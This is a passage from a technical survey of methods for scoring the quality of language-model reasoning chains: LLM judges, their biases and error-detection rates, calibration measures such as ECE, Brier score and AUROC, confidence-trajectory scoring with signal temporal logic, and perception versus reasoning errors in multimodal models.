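| Plain GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Definition only | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Maieutics only | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Dialectic only | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| All except definition | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
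| All except maieutics | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All except dialectic | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Most of the improvement came from GSM8K and e-SNLI, but different strategies mattered on each. On GSM8K, removing dialectic lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.62, while removing maieutics hardly changed it. On e-SNLI, maieutics alone did as well as all three strategies together. The gains on DROP and Cosmos QA were small, and on Cosmos QA the judge did slightly better without dialectic. He and colleagues sensibly advise trying each strategy separately on a new dataset and combining those that help.

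The prompt's exact wording had little effect. Across the original prompt and five rewordings, the average correlation was 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and changing the worked example gave the same result. But every rewording kept the same instructions, so this test does not cover prompts that ask for something different. The full prompt cost less than 2.1 times as much as the plain one.

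With all three strategies, the judge gave exactly the same score as the human raters for 52% of chains on average, compared with 48% for plain GPT-4. Agreement on whether a chain deserved a 5 improved more, from 69% to 80%. SocREval is therefore better suited to ranking chains or picking the best ones than to distinguishing a 2 from a 3.

### What the correlation measures

On GSM8K, human raters generally gave high scores to chains with correct answers and lower scores to chains with wrong ones. Plain GPT-4 overrated the chains with wrong answers, and SocREval did so much less. A judge could match the human ratings fairly well by solving the problem and comparing answers, without examining the steps. Using dialectic alone gave a correlation of 0.74, which fits this explanation. He and colleagues do not report how well answer correctness alone predicts the ratings, so it is unclear how much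 of the gain came from checking answers.

The appendix to their paper compares the scores with specific errors that the experts marked. For a yes-or-no label, Somers' D is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen chain with the error lower than a randomly chosen chain without it, minus the chance that it scores the flawed chain higher. These are the results with all three strategies.

| Error marked by experts | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA |
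|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Missing step | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Factual error | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Redundancy | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

On Cosmos QA, SocREval scores barely separated chains with logic errors from those without. The scores separated them much better on GSM8K, but this does not prove that the judge followed the logic, because a logic error in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer, which the judge can detect by solving the problem itself. Across the four datasets, dropping the definition strategy raised the average correlation with logic errors from 0.36 to 0.42, even though it lowered agreement on overall quality. The prompt that best matches overall ratings may therefore not be the best for finding logic errors.

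Some responses contained almost no reasoning to judge. One complete response from DROP was "Kris Brown kicked 4 field goals. The answer is No." In DROP, e-SNLI and Cosmos QA, the model also chose its answer before writing the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A high score on these datasets is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

A single overall score also cannot locate a faulty step, and the judge's written analysis may identify the wrong one. In one problem, Blake runs the length of a 100-yard field and back 15 times. Kelly does this once, then runs to the 40-yard line and back 34 times. Blake covers 3,000 yards and Kelly covers 200 + 2,720 = 2,920, so Blake runs 80 yards farther. The chain left out Kelly's first run and counted only one direction for both runners, which gave totals of 1,500 and 1,360 yards and an answer of 140.

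With dialectic alone, the judge made a matching mistake: it wrote Kelly's distance as 2 × 40 × 34 but gave the result as 1,360, half the true product. Its own answer was therefore also 140, and it gave the chain a 4. With all three strategies, it gave the chain a 2, the same as the human rating, and the paper presents this as a success. But the judge left out Kelly's first run, so its own answer was 280, and it wrongly stated that the chain had calculated Kelly's distance correctly.

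The judge's score can also contradict its own solution. In another problem, a player scores 4 points and then 5, which is 25% more, for a total of 9. The judge gave the chain a 1 even though the chain was correct and agreed with the judge's own solution.

### The missing cross-examination

SocREval leaves out elenchus, the Socratic strategy of cross-examination, because its datasets do not require evidence beyond the text supplied. He et al. suggest that elenchus could matter for tasks without enough context, such as StrategyQA, whose questions depend on unstated background facts.

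This reason fits the way CRIT applies elenchus, since its prompts ask what evidence supports each reason and where it comes from. But Chang defines the strategy more broadly, as a series of questions that test whether beliefs are consistent and arguments valid. A chain can contradict itself or draw an unsupported conclusion even when it includes all the evidence. Elenchus is among the closest of the ten strategies to a test of validity, so any score meant to measure logical quality is incomplete without it. A prompt based on elenchus could ask, for each step, which earlier statements it relies on and whether they could all be true while the step was false. He et al. did not test such a prompt.

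*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that narrower questions did help. A single judge that assessed the whole solution agreed poorly with human labels on 80 examples. The researchers then used one judge for the final answer and four others for particular kinds of reasoning error. This system reached an F1 score of 0.93 on the same 80 examples, but they were used to develop it, so it could score lower on new solutions.

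### Finding the faulty step

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested more directly whether judges notice an invalid step. They took 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They then used a model to rewrite one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed. They call the property they tested "causal faithfulness", but it corresponds to validity. The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini.

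When the judges saw the altered step with only the steps before it, they flagged it 83–95% of the time, but they also flagged 10–30% of the original, correct steps. Finding the error in a complete chain was harder. They identified the exact step in 56–68% of cases and reported an error in 40–55% of the chains that had none.

False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Given complete chains, o4-mini reported an error in 94% of the altered ones and 40% of the flawless ones. If 10 of 100 chains contained an error, it would flag about 9 of them along with 36 flawless chains, so four out of five flags would be wrong. Checking each step separately does not solve the problem. With a false-alarm rate of 10% per step, a flawless chain of 13 steps (the median length in the study) would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent.

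The judges were also poor at noticing gaps. Even after Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the middle steps, the judges rated the chains at about 3 out of 4 for completeness. SocREval's correlation of 0.92 with missing steps on GSM8K seems to conflict with this. The results probably differ because steps missing from the GSM8K chains led to wrong answers, while the shortened chains in *C2-Faith* kept their original endings.

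*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,995 reasoning chains in which GPT-4o had planted errors. "Socratic" refers to the six kinds of reasoning the benchmark covers, such as breaking a problem into parts or deducing a conclusion, not to how the judge works. Four judges, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accurately classified 83–84% of correct steps but only 58–69% of faulty ones.

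Redundancy was especially hard to detect. GPT-4o scored 88.7 at finding the error when a chain combined its results into an unsound final conclusion, but only 52.7 when the error was an unnecessary extra conclusion. Random guessing scores 50. A judge can therefore be fairly good at finding false conclusions and still measure informativeness poorly.

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps from leading models' solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. They scored judges by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on faulty steps, so a judge that approves every step scores 0. GPT-4.1 scored 24.7, and weaker judges generally accepted nearly every step. GPT-5 scored 85.8, but its score fell to 69.7 when it had to identify the first faulty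 step.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran newer judges on the same benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the faulty steps. With the benchmark's original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than GPT-5. Models released since then may do better.

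These scores measure more than validity, because the *Hard2Verify* annotators marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even when it followed correctly from that mistake. If a chain miscounts Janet's eggs for sale as 10 and then multiplies by $2 to get $20, the multiplication is valid but still counts as wrong. The score for the first faulty step is more relevant to finding the original error, and it is lower.

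Using several judges helped the weaker models. Wang and colleagues had three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b read each solution independently and then discuss their findings. The panel scored 82.3, well above Opus 4.6, at about 16% of the cost. Most of the gain came from pooling, since each copy caught errors the others missed. A majority vote worked less well because the judges seldom flagged exactly the same step.

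The written diagnoses also seem to have some value. In one experiment, a model retried competition problems after a panel had flagged suspected errors in its reasoning. It answered 71.2% correctly when it saw only the locations of the suspected errors, and 76.2% when it also saw the panel's explanations and severity ratings. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the explanations were accurate.

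Judge models fall further behind when a problem permits formal proof. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three judge models with human experts on whether each step of a proof was valid. The judges agreed with the experts on 77–87% of steps, even with reference solutions. A system that translated the steps into formal logic and ran a theorem prover agreed on 98–99% without reference solutions. *LogicGraph* generated its problems from formal logic, which makes them easier to translate than ordinary prose.

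### Strictness and bias

Judges also differ in strictness. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade almost 595,000 steps from maths solutions. It accepted 83% of them, compared with 91% in the human labels, and was harshest on calculations, steps that verify earlier work and steps late in a chain. The judges in *Socratic-PRMBench* instead accepted too many faulty steps. A pass mark that suits one judge and dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

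Murugaboopathy and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini how its grades differed from the human labels and asked it to grade new steps. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. Approving every step would have scored 91.6% but caught no errors. The feedback made the judge less strict but no better at separating sound steps from unsound ones when both kinds were weighted equally.

Style can also affect the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured longer answers and eloquent but less accurate ones. In another study it covers, judges gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, while human raters did not. When judges score chains, one with a note that a case is unchecked may therefore score lower than one that skips the case without comment.

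*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning before the verdict reduced some biases in a small model, Qwen 3 4B, which fits the benefit of maieutics in SocREval. The tests included distractions such as irrelevant details and claims about what most people prefer. The model's scores rose from 83–91% to 91–94% when it reasoned first, but those figures exclude the bias towards long answers, which was harder to overcome. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) also cites a study in which stronger reasoning models had larger judging biases.

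Information in the prompt can outweigh what the judge finds for itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but a false note from a supposed expert led it to mark the task as failed. Showing a judge the scores from an earlier check carries a similar risk.

Even a recent judge can accept reasoning that never reaches an answer. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a rule-based grader on 997 maths responses. GPT-5.5 had the reference answer but still accepted eight responses that stopped partway through. Such cases were rare, and a program that checks for a final answer would catch them.

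Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output, is harder to measure. He and colleagues left open whether GPT-4 could fairly judge chains it had written. Researchers often test for this bias by having a model compare its own wrong answer with another model's correct one, but a model that got a question wrong may also struggle to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. On one set of reading questions, Llama 4 Scout had favoured its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance with this control. Some bias remained,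 including a gap of almost 23 points for Gemma 2 9B on general instructions.

Choosing a judge from a different model family removes this bias, but both models can still make the same mistake, as the chain and the judge did in the running problem. Mixing models within a panel might reduce this risk, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments, three copies of gpt-oss-120b did about as well as panels of different models, while three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B scored only 72.5. The models' ability seemed to matter more than their variety.

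## Scoring a chain by how its confidence moves from step to step

Mao and colleagues treat the model's confidence at each step as a signal over time and score the signal's shape, whereas methods that use knowledge graphs or judge models work from the chain's text. For example, a model that is unsure of one step and almost certain of the next may be basing the second step on a guess. The method doesn't need a human-written solution or a judge model, but it does need some questions with known answers to set its thresholds.

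### Where the confidence values come from

The most direct source for a step's confidence is its token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token before choosing one. In *Confidence over Time*, a follow-up to the first study, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) average the probabilities of the tokens in each step. If a step has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, its confidence is 0.8.

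This value measures how predictable the wording was, given the question and everything the model had already written, including its mistakes. If the model has miscounted Janet's eggs for sale as 10, the next step, "10 × $2 = $20", may be highly predictable. A correct step can also get a low value because there were several good ways to word it.

Another option is self-report, where the model is prompted to state its confidence. Internal measures use the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Mao and colleagues test all three sources but give no formula for any of them, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose a formula.

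Two questions in their paper show that all three confidence measures can be slightly higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. The first is whether x > −9 is a necessary or sufficient condition for the angle between the vectors (2, 3) and (x, 6) to be acute. The model answered that it is both, but it is only necessary, because at x = 4 the vectors point the same way and the angle is 0. The model's confidence was 0.99 by token probabilities, 0.98 by self-report and 0.99 by the internal measure. On the second question, about a parabola, the model answered correctly, and the values were 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97.

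### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets three of them right, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.5 and gets two right, a gap of 0.1. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

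The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The three right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each, the two wrong answers at 0.9 add 0.81 each, and the five answers at 0.5 add 0.25 each. Dividing the total of 2.9 by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.29. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For a yes-or-no outcome, Somers' D equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so an AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to a D of 0.2.

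The table compares the model in this example with a rule that assigns 0.5 to every answer.

| Measure | The model's own confidence | 0.5 for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The constant guess scores best on the first two measures even though it doesn't help decide which answers to trust. In general, if a fraction a of a model's answers are right, assigning a confidence of a to every answer gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of a × (1 − a). A confidence score should at least have a lower Brier score than this, and its AUROC should be well above 0.5.

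### Signal temporal logic

Engineers use signal temporal logic (STL) for tasks such as planning and controlling the motion of robots. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "confidence is at least 0.7", and its two main operators are "always" and "eventually".

Besides true or false, STL gives a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a statement holds or fails. For the statement "confidence is at least 0.7", the robustness at a step is the confidence minus 0.7. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the steps it covers, because a single failure makes the whole statement false. "Eventually" takes the highest, because one success is enough. With confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, "always at least 0.7" has a robustness of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, while "eventually at least 0.7" has a robustness of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

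### Four smoothing rules

Before applying STL, Mao and colleagues smooth the signal to reduce sudden rises in confidence, especially after a doubtful step. The table applies each of their four proposed smoothing rules to the confidences 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, with illustrative settings.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal minimum smoothing | Caps each value at the lowest earlier value plus a margin of 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 |
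| Exponential decay smoothing | Blends each value equally with the average of the earlier ones | 0.45, 0.475, 0.708 |
| Monotonic penalty smoothing | Averages a value with the previous one if confidence is rising from below 0.7 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.725 |
| Guarded smoothing | Caps a value at 0.7 plus a tolerance of 0.1 if the previous one was below 0.7 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 |

Causal minimum smoothing is the strictest. The second value stays at 0.5 because its cap is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The third value's cap is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so it falls from 0.95 to 0.6. Every later value has the same cap or a lower one, so one doubtful step limits the rest of the chain even if the model later resolves the doubt.

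The printed formula for exponential decay smoothing makes constant confidence appear to rise. It divides the sum of the earlier values by t, the number of the current step, although there are only t − 1 of them. A signal that stays at 0.9 therefore becomes 0.45, 0.675 and 0.75 over the first three steps. Dividing by t − 1 and leaving the first value unchanged would correct this.

### What the three formulas measure

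Mao and colleagues then apply one of three formulas, each of which gives its own score:

- "Eventually confident" requires confidence to rise above a threshold at some step. Its robustness is the highest confidence minus the threshold.
- "Always stable or increasing" requires confidence never to drop sharply. Its robustness is the smallest change between neighbouring steps, counting drops as negative, plus a tolerance.
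- "Locally smooth" requires confidence not to change much in either direction. Its robustness is the tolerance minus the largest change.

They replace any negative robustness with 0 and use the result directly as the confidence score. The next table shows the scores for four signals, with a threshold of 0.7 and both tolerances set to 0.3.

| Confidence signal | Eventually confident | Never dropping sharply | Locally smooth |
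|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Without smoothing, the first formula depends only on the highest value, so reordering the steps would not change the score. One easy opening step, such as restating the question, could satisfy it.

The score's scale also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a model that is steadily 98% sure scores 0.28, and no chain can score above 0.3. A score of 0.28 looks well calibrated if the model is right about 28% of the time, but badly underconfident if it is right 98% of the time. Correcting this would require lowering the threshold almost to 0, and almost any chain would then meet the requirement that its confidence eventually exceed the threshold.

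The other two formulas depend only on changes in confidence, so each gives any flat signal a score equal to the formula's tolerance, whether the model is steadily 10% or 99% sure. "Locally smooth" also penalises a chain whose confidence climbs steadily as the model works through a problem.

A search on held-out questions with known answers sets the thresholds and tolerances. This search could produce good calibration trivially. If most signals are nearly flat and the model is right 30% of the time, a tolerance of 0.3 gives most chains a score close to 0.3, and the ECE is close to 0. The paper does not list the selected values, so it is unclear to what extent this happened.

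### The test on exam questions

Mao and colleagues tested the method with Qwen-7B, a small open model, on 432 multiple-choice maths questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. OpenAI's o1 model helped to rewrite each question twice, which gave 1,296 items. Because each question appears in three versions, the items provide less independent evidence than 1,296 separate questions would.

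Rewriting some of the questions may also have changed their correct answers. The paper treats √x ≤ 4 and x² ≤ 16 as equivalent conditions on integers, but the first allows 0 to 16 and the second allows −4 to 4. Each rewritten question kept the original answer, so a change like this would make the answer key wrong.

The table gives the ECE for each source of confidence. For the temporal-logic formulas and the smoothed average, it shows the best result among the smoothing options.

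| Method | Token probabilities | Self-report | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single confidence value | 0.324 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.173 |
| Histogram binning | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.185 |
| Average over steps | 0.141 | 0.542 | 0.603 |
| Average after smoothing | 0.107 | 0.486 | 0.573 |
| Eventually confident | 0.174 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Never dropping sharply | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
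| Locally smooth | 0.122 | 0.076 | 0.083 |

The internal measure improves most, from 0.694 to 0.056, and self-report improves almost as much. With token probabilities, however, a plain average after causal minimum smoothing scores 0.107, better than every version of temporal logic. Its lead over the best formula is only 0.007, much less than the variation between runs.

For self-report and the internal measure, the plain average is a weak comparison because it doesn't use the known answers, while the STL thresholds do. Temperature scaling and histogram binning are fairer comparisons because they also use known answers to adjust confidence. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar answers in a separate sample. On self-report, it scored 0.095 and the best formula scored 0.076, again a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Temporal logic has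 a clearer advantage on the internal measure.

Some combinations were unstable. Over three runs, "eventually confident" with exponential decay smoothing had an average ECE of 0.500 on the internal measure and a standard deviation of 0.497.

### Comparison with a constant guess

The Brier scores are much less impressive, ranging from 0.218 to 0.257 across all the temporal-logic variants, while assigning 0.5 to every answer scores 0.25. The paper's text reports a Brier score of 0.056 for "never dropping sharply" on the internal measure, but its table gives 0.253. The lower figure is that combination's ECE, so it seems to come from the wrong table.

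A better constant guess would be the model's own accuracy. Mao and colleagues don't report this, but their results for a single self-reported confidence value give a rough estimate. If the model gave almost every answer a similar confidence c and got a share a right, its ECE would be c − a and its Brier score would be (c − a)² + a × (1 − a). The reported ECE of 0.692 and Brier score of 0.677 then imply an accuracy of about 0.27 and a confidence of about 0.96. If the model were instead completely confident in every answer, its accuracy would be 0.31 based on the ECE or 0.32 based on the Brier score. Its accuracy is therefore probably about 0.3, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

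Assigning 0.3 to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or between 0.20 and 0.22 given the uncertainty about accuracy, and an ECE close to 0. The best temporal-logic score and the score for the smoothed average of token probabilities are both 0.218, which is within this range. If the inference is right, these results give no evidence that the method can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

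The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. With an accuracy of 0.3, a score with an ECE of 0.056 would normally have a Brier score near 0.21, not 0.253. A few very large errors could explain the difference, as could different settings for the two measures.

### Formulas mined from data

The follow-up study replaces the hand-written formulas with ones found automatically. Mao, Venkat and colleagues start with simple templates such as "confidence always stays above a threshold" or "confidence ends low". A search combines these into longer formulas and keeps those that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of the resulting formulas indicate a right answer and others a wrong one.

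The study also changes how robustness becomes a confidence score:

confidence = sigmoid(α × robustness + β)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and its parameters α and β are learned during training. With α = 5 and β = 0, a robustness of 0.28 becomes 0.80 and a robustness of −0.2 becomes 0.27. The sigmoid removes the ceiling in the earlier method and keeps the information in negative scores.

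A second neural network sets the thresholds for each question from the question's text and the confidence signal. This may be useful, but it makes the score harder to interpret. The network could learn to recognise difficult questions and lower their scores, which would improve calibration without revealing anything about the chain.

Failure patterns carried over between tasks better than success patterns did. The researchers compared the formulas mined on different tasks by Jaccard similarity, the number of formulas two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Average similarity was 0.74–0.81 for failure patterns and 0.47–0.55 for success patterns. When they applied formulas mined on one collection of tasks to three others, using only the failure patterns gave a lower ECE in eight of nine comparisons.

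The asymmetry is a little puzzling because some of the patterns are opposites. "Confidence always stays above 0.5" is false exactly when "confidence eventually falls to 0.5 or below" is true. Opposite patterns with the same threshold contain the same information, so their different labels alone don't explain why one transfers better.

The next table compares the full method with a plain average of token probabilities on Qwen3-8B, one of the three models. CLadder tests causal reasoning, SciQ contains science questions, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a mix of difficult tasks.

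| Task | ECE, plain average | ECE, temporal logic | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 0.200 | 0.035 | 0.718 | 0.735 |
| BBH | 0.339 | 0.052 | 0.536 | 0.650 |
| SciQ | 0.055 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.521 |
| Gaokao maths | 0.150 | 0.109 | 0.800 | 0.777 |

For all three models, the method had a lower ECE than any of the five baselines on CLadder and BBH. It did less well elsewhere. On Gaokao maths, for example, a method that uses the model's hidden states had a lower ECE for Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

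AUROC is a fairer measure than ECE for comparing temporal logic with the plain average, because the average was not trained on right and wrong answers. Rescaling the average using known answers could reduce its ECE without changing its AUROC, as long as the answers stayed in the same order. By AUROC, temporal logic was clearly better on BBH and slightly better on CLadder and SciQ, but worse on Gaokao maths.

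On CLadder, Llama-3-8B had an almost perfect ECE of 0.009 but an AUROC of 0.519, barely above chance, so ECE alone is not enough. In a separate study of how many templates to use, the AUROC was between 0.610 and 0.617 with 2, 10 or 16 templates. That corresponds to a Somers' D of about 0.23, which is enough for a weak warning sign but too low for deciding whether to accept an individual chain.

### Other ways to follow confidence along a chain

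Averaging can hide early doubts, a problem that *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (Mao and Venkat, 2026) tries to solve. The method first selects tokens strongly linked to the previous step, as measured by vector similarity. It then updates a running value, p = δ × confidence at this step + (1 − δ) × previous p. With δ = 0.4, confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95 give running values of 0.9, 0.74 and 0.824. The doubt at the second step lowers the final value, but its effect fades over later steps, unlike with causal minimum smoothing.

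On Gaokao maths with Qwen3-8B, this method had an ECE of 3.63%, compared with 14.04% for average token probability. On CLadder with Gemma 3, the two were almost equal, at 11.00% and 11.31%. Without AUROC figures, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement on Gaokao came from separating right answers from wrong ones.

Another signal is the model's confidence in its final answer after each step. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut off a finished chain after each step, ask the model for an immediate answer and record the probability of the full chain's final answer. This suits multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers are known in advance.

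On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the plain average of these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.752 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.53–0.54 for measures based only on the final output. Giving later steps more weight raised the AUROC to 0.759, and the gains on three other datasets were similarly small. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking about the answer after every step, and weighting the values by their order added little.

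The same signal can also help test faithfulness. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses it to check whether confidence in the final answer shifts as the model adds steps. If confidence is already high before the first step and stays high, the chain may have had little influence on the answer. A perfectly flat signal is therefore a possible warning in this test, though the "locally smooth" criterion would give it the highest possible score.

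*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measures agreement among sampled answers instead. After each step, the model completes the solution five times. The entropy of these answers is 0 if all five agree and rises as they spread out; a three-to-two split gives 0.67. Zhao then checks whether entropy increases by more than a small tolerance between any two consecutive steps.

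In a test on 300 grade-school maths problems, 221 chains had no such increase, and 68.8% of them reached the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. On the full set of 1,319 problems, chains without an increase were right 93.2% of the time and the rest 81.7%. On 500 harder problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

The shape of this signal therefore contains some information, but in the first test, 31.2% of the chains in which it fell steadily were wrong. Simpler signals also did fairly well. Preferring shorter chains ranked them equally well by one summary measure. Sampling three complete chains and keeping the problems with the most agreement gave 70.6% accuracy on the same share of problems.

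Zhao also reports that the ECE of token probabilities rises from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This may reflect which chains reach the eighth step, rather than the model becoming more overconfident as it reasons. The confidence values at the first step were all between 0.802 and 0.818, and the overall accuracy was 63%, so the difference between confidence and accuracy gives an ECE of about 0.18. Average confidence changed little at later steps. But only longer chains have an eighth step, and these probably come from harder problems. An accuracy of about 50% among them would be enough to produce an ECE of 0.31.

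Confidence can also help choose among many attempts at the same question. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measure confidence over windows of up to 2,048 tokens, so they don't need to split a long chain into steps. They generate 512 chains, keep the most confident tenth and choose the answer by a vote among those.

Using confidence at the end of each chain raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, from 97.0% with ordinary voting to 99.9%. On HMMT, another competition, it lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's overconfidence on problems it gets wrong, which they call a key limitation.

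Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network to predict whether a chain's answer is right from its token confidences alone, without the question or the chain's text. Confidence near the end of the chain was the most informative. Weighting votes by these predictions raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points over ordinary voting, or about one to two more correct answers in a test set of 300 questions.

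The results were weakest on ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reading with plausible wrong options. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the predictions were only modestly better than chance. They improved substantially with a 7-billion-parameter model. The signal may be stronger in larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Confident fallacies

These methods all try to predict whether the final answer is right. Apart from the question text in the follow-up study, they use only measures of the model's certainty. Replacing every sentence of a chain with nonsense while keeping the same confidence values would not change the scores from the three STL formulas. They cannot test validity, which depends on what the steps assert.

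In the question about the two vectors, for example, the model overlooked the exception at x = 4, so its conclusion did not follow. If the highest confidence in that chain was 0.99, "eventually confident" with a threshold of 0.7 gives it a score of 0.29. The correct solution to the parabola problem, with a highest confidence of 0.98, gets 0.28, slightly less than the fallacy.

A fallacy that leads to the right answer is even harder to catch. For example, a model could be certain that cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is a valid way to get 1/4. If a confidence score were tuned on final answers, this chain would count as a success, and high confidence would be the correct prediction. Better calibration would therefore not expose the bad step.

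The scores can also penalise good reasoning. Fu and colleagues associate drops in confidence with words such as "wait" and "however", which a model may also write when it notices and corrects a mistake. Causal minimum smoothing would then keep the confidence of every later step low. One of the failure patterns in *Confidence over Time* is "recovery", where confidence is low at one step and high at another. This pattern may help to predict wrong answers on average, but a successful correction would also count as a warning sign.

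With a judge model, the score can take the content of the steps into account. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first estimates confidence in the conclusion from the model's hidden states. A judge model then labels whether each step is supported by the context, coherent with the previous steps and helpful in reaching the conclusion. A trained calibrator adjusts the first estimate using these labels and other features of the chain. Compared with earlier methods, *ChainUQ* improved AUROC by a relative 3.1% on average and reduced ECE by up to 45%.

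This could lower the score of a confident chain with an unsupported step if the judge flags that step. But the calibrator still learns to predict whether the conclusion is correct. A chain that reaches the right answer through an invalid step counts as a positive example in training, which can weaken the effect of the judge's labels on the score. Anyone looking for invalid steps would do better to keep the judge's labels separate from the score.

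## Scoring chains about images

A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, has to get some of its premises from the image, so it can go wrong in what it sees or in what it infers. Suppose a photo shows a bowl with three apples and two pears, and the question is how many pieces of fruit will remain if someone eats one. One model misreads the image and counts four apples, then correctly adds the two pears to get six and subtracts one to get five. A second model counts the fruit correctly but makes a reasoning error, adding three and two to get six, so it also answers five.

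The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If a model counted three apples as four and then added four and two to get five, it would still reach the right answer.

*Lost in Perception* (2026) points out that final-answer accuracy measures seeing and reasoning together. It adds that most checks of individual steps treat a solution as self-contained and don't test whether the model read the image correctly. A judge that saw only the text of the first chain about the fruit would find nothing wrong with it.

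Separating the two kinds of error also helps explain what a change to a model achieved. *ThinkWise* (2026), a method for training models to decide when to reason at length, sorts failures into perception errors, reasoning errors that follow a correct reading of the image, calculation errors, and long reasoning that drifts away from the image. With this training, the share of perception errors in a sample of 200 failures fell by 8.4 percentage points, while the shares of reasoning and calculation errors rose by 5.9 and 8.5 points. Removing one kind of error raises the share of the others among the remaining failures, so these increases don't mean that the model became worse at reasoning.

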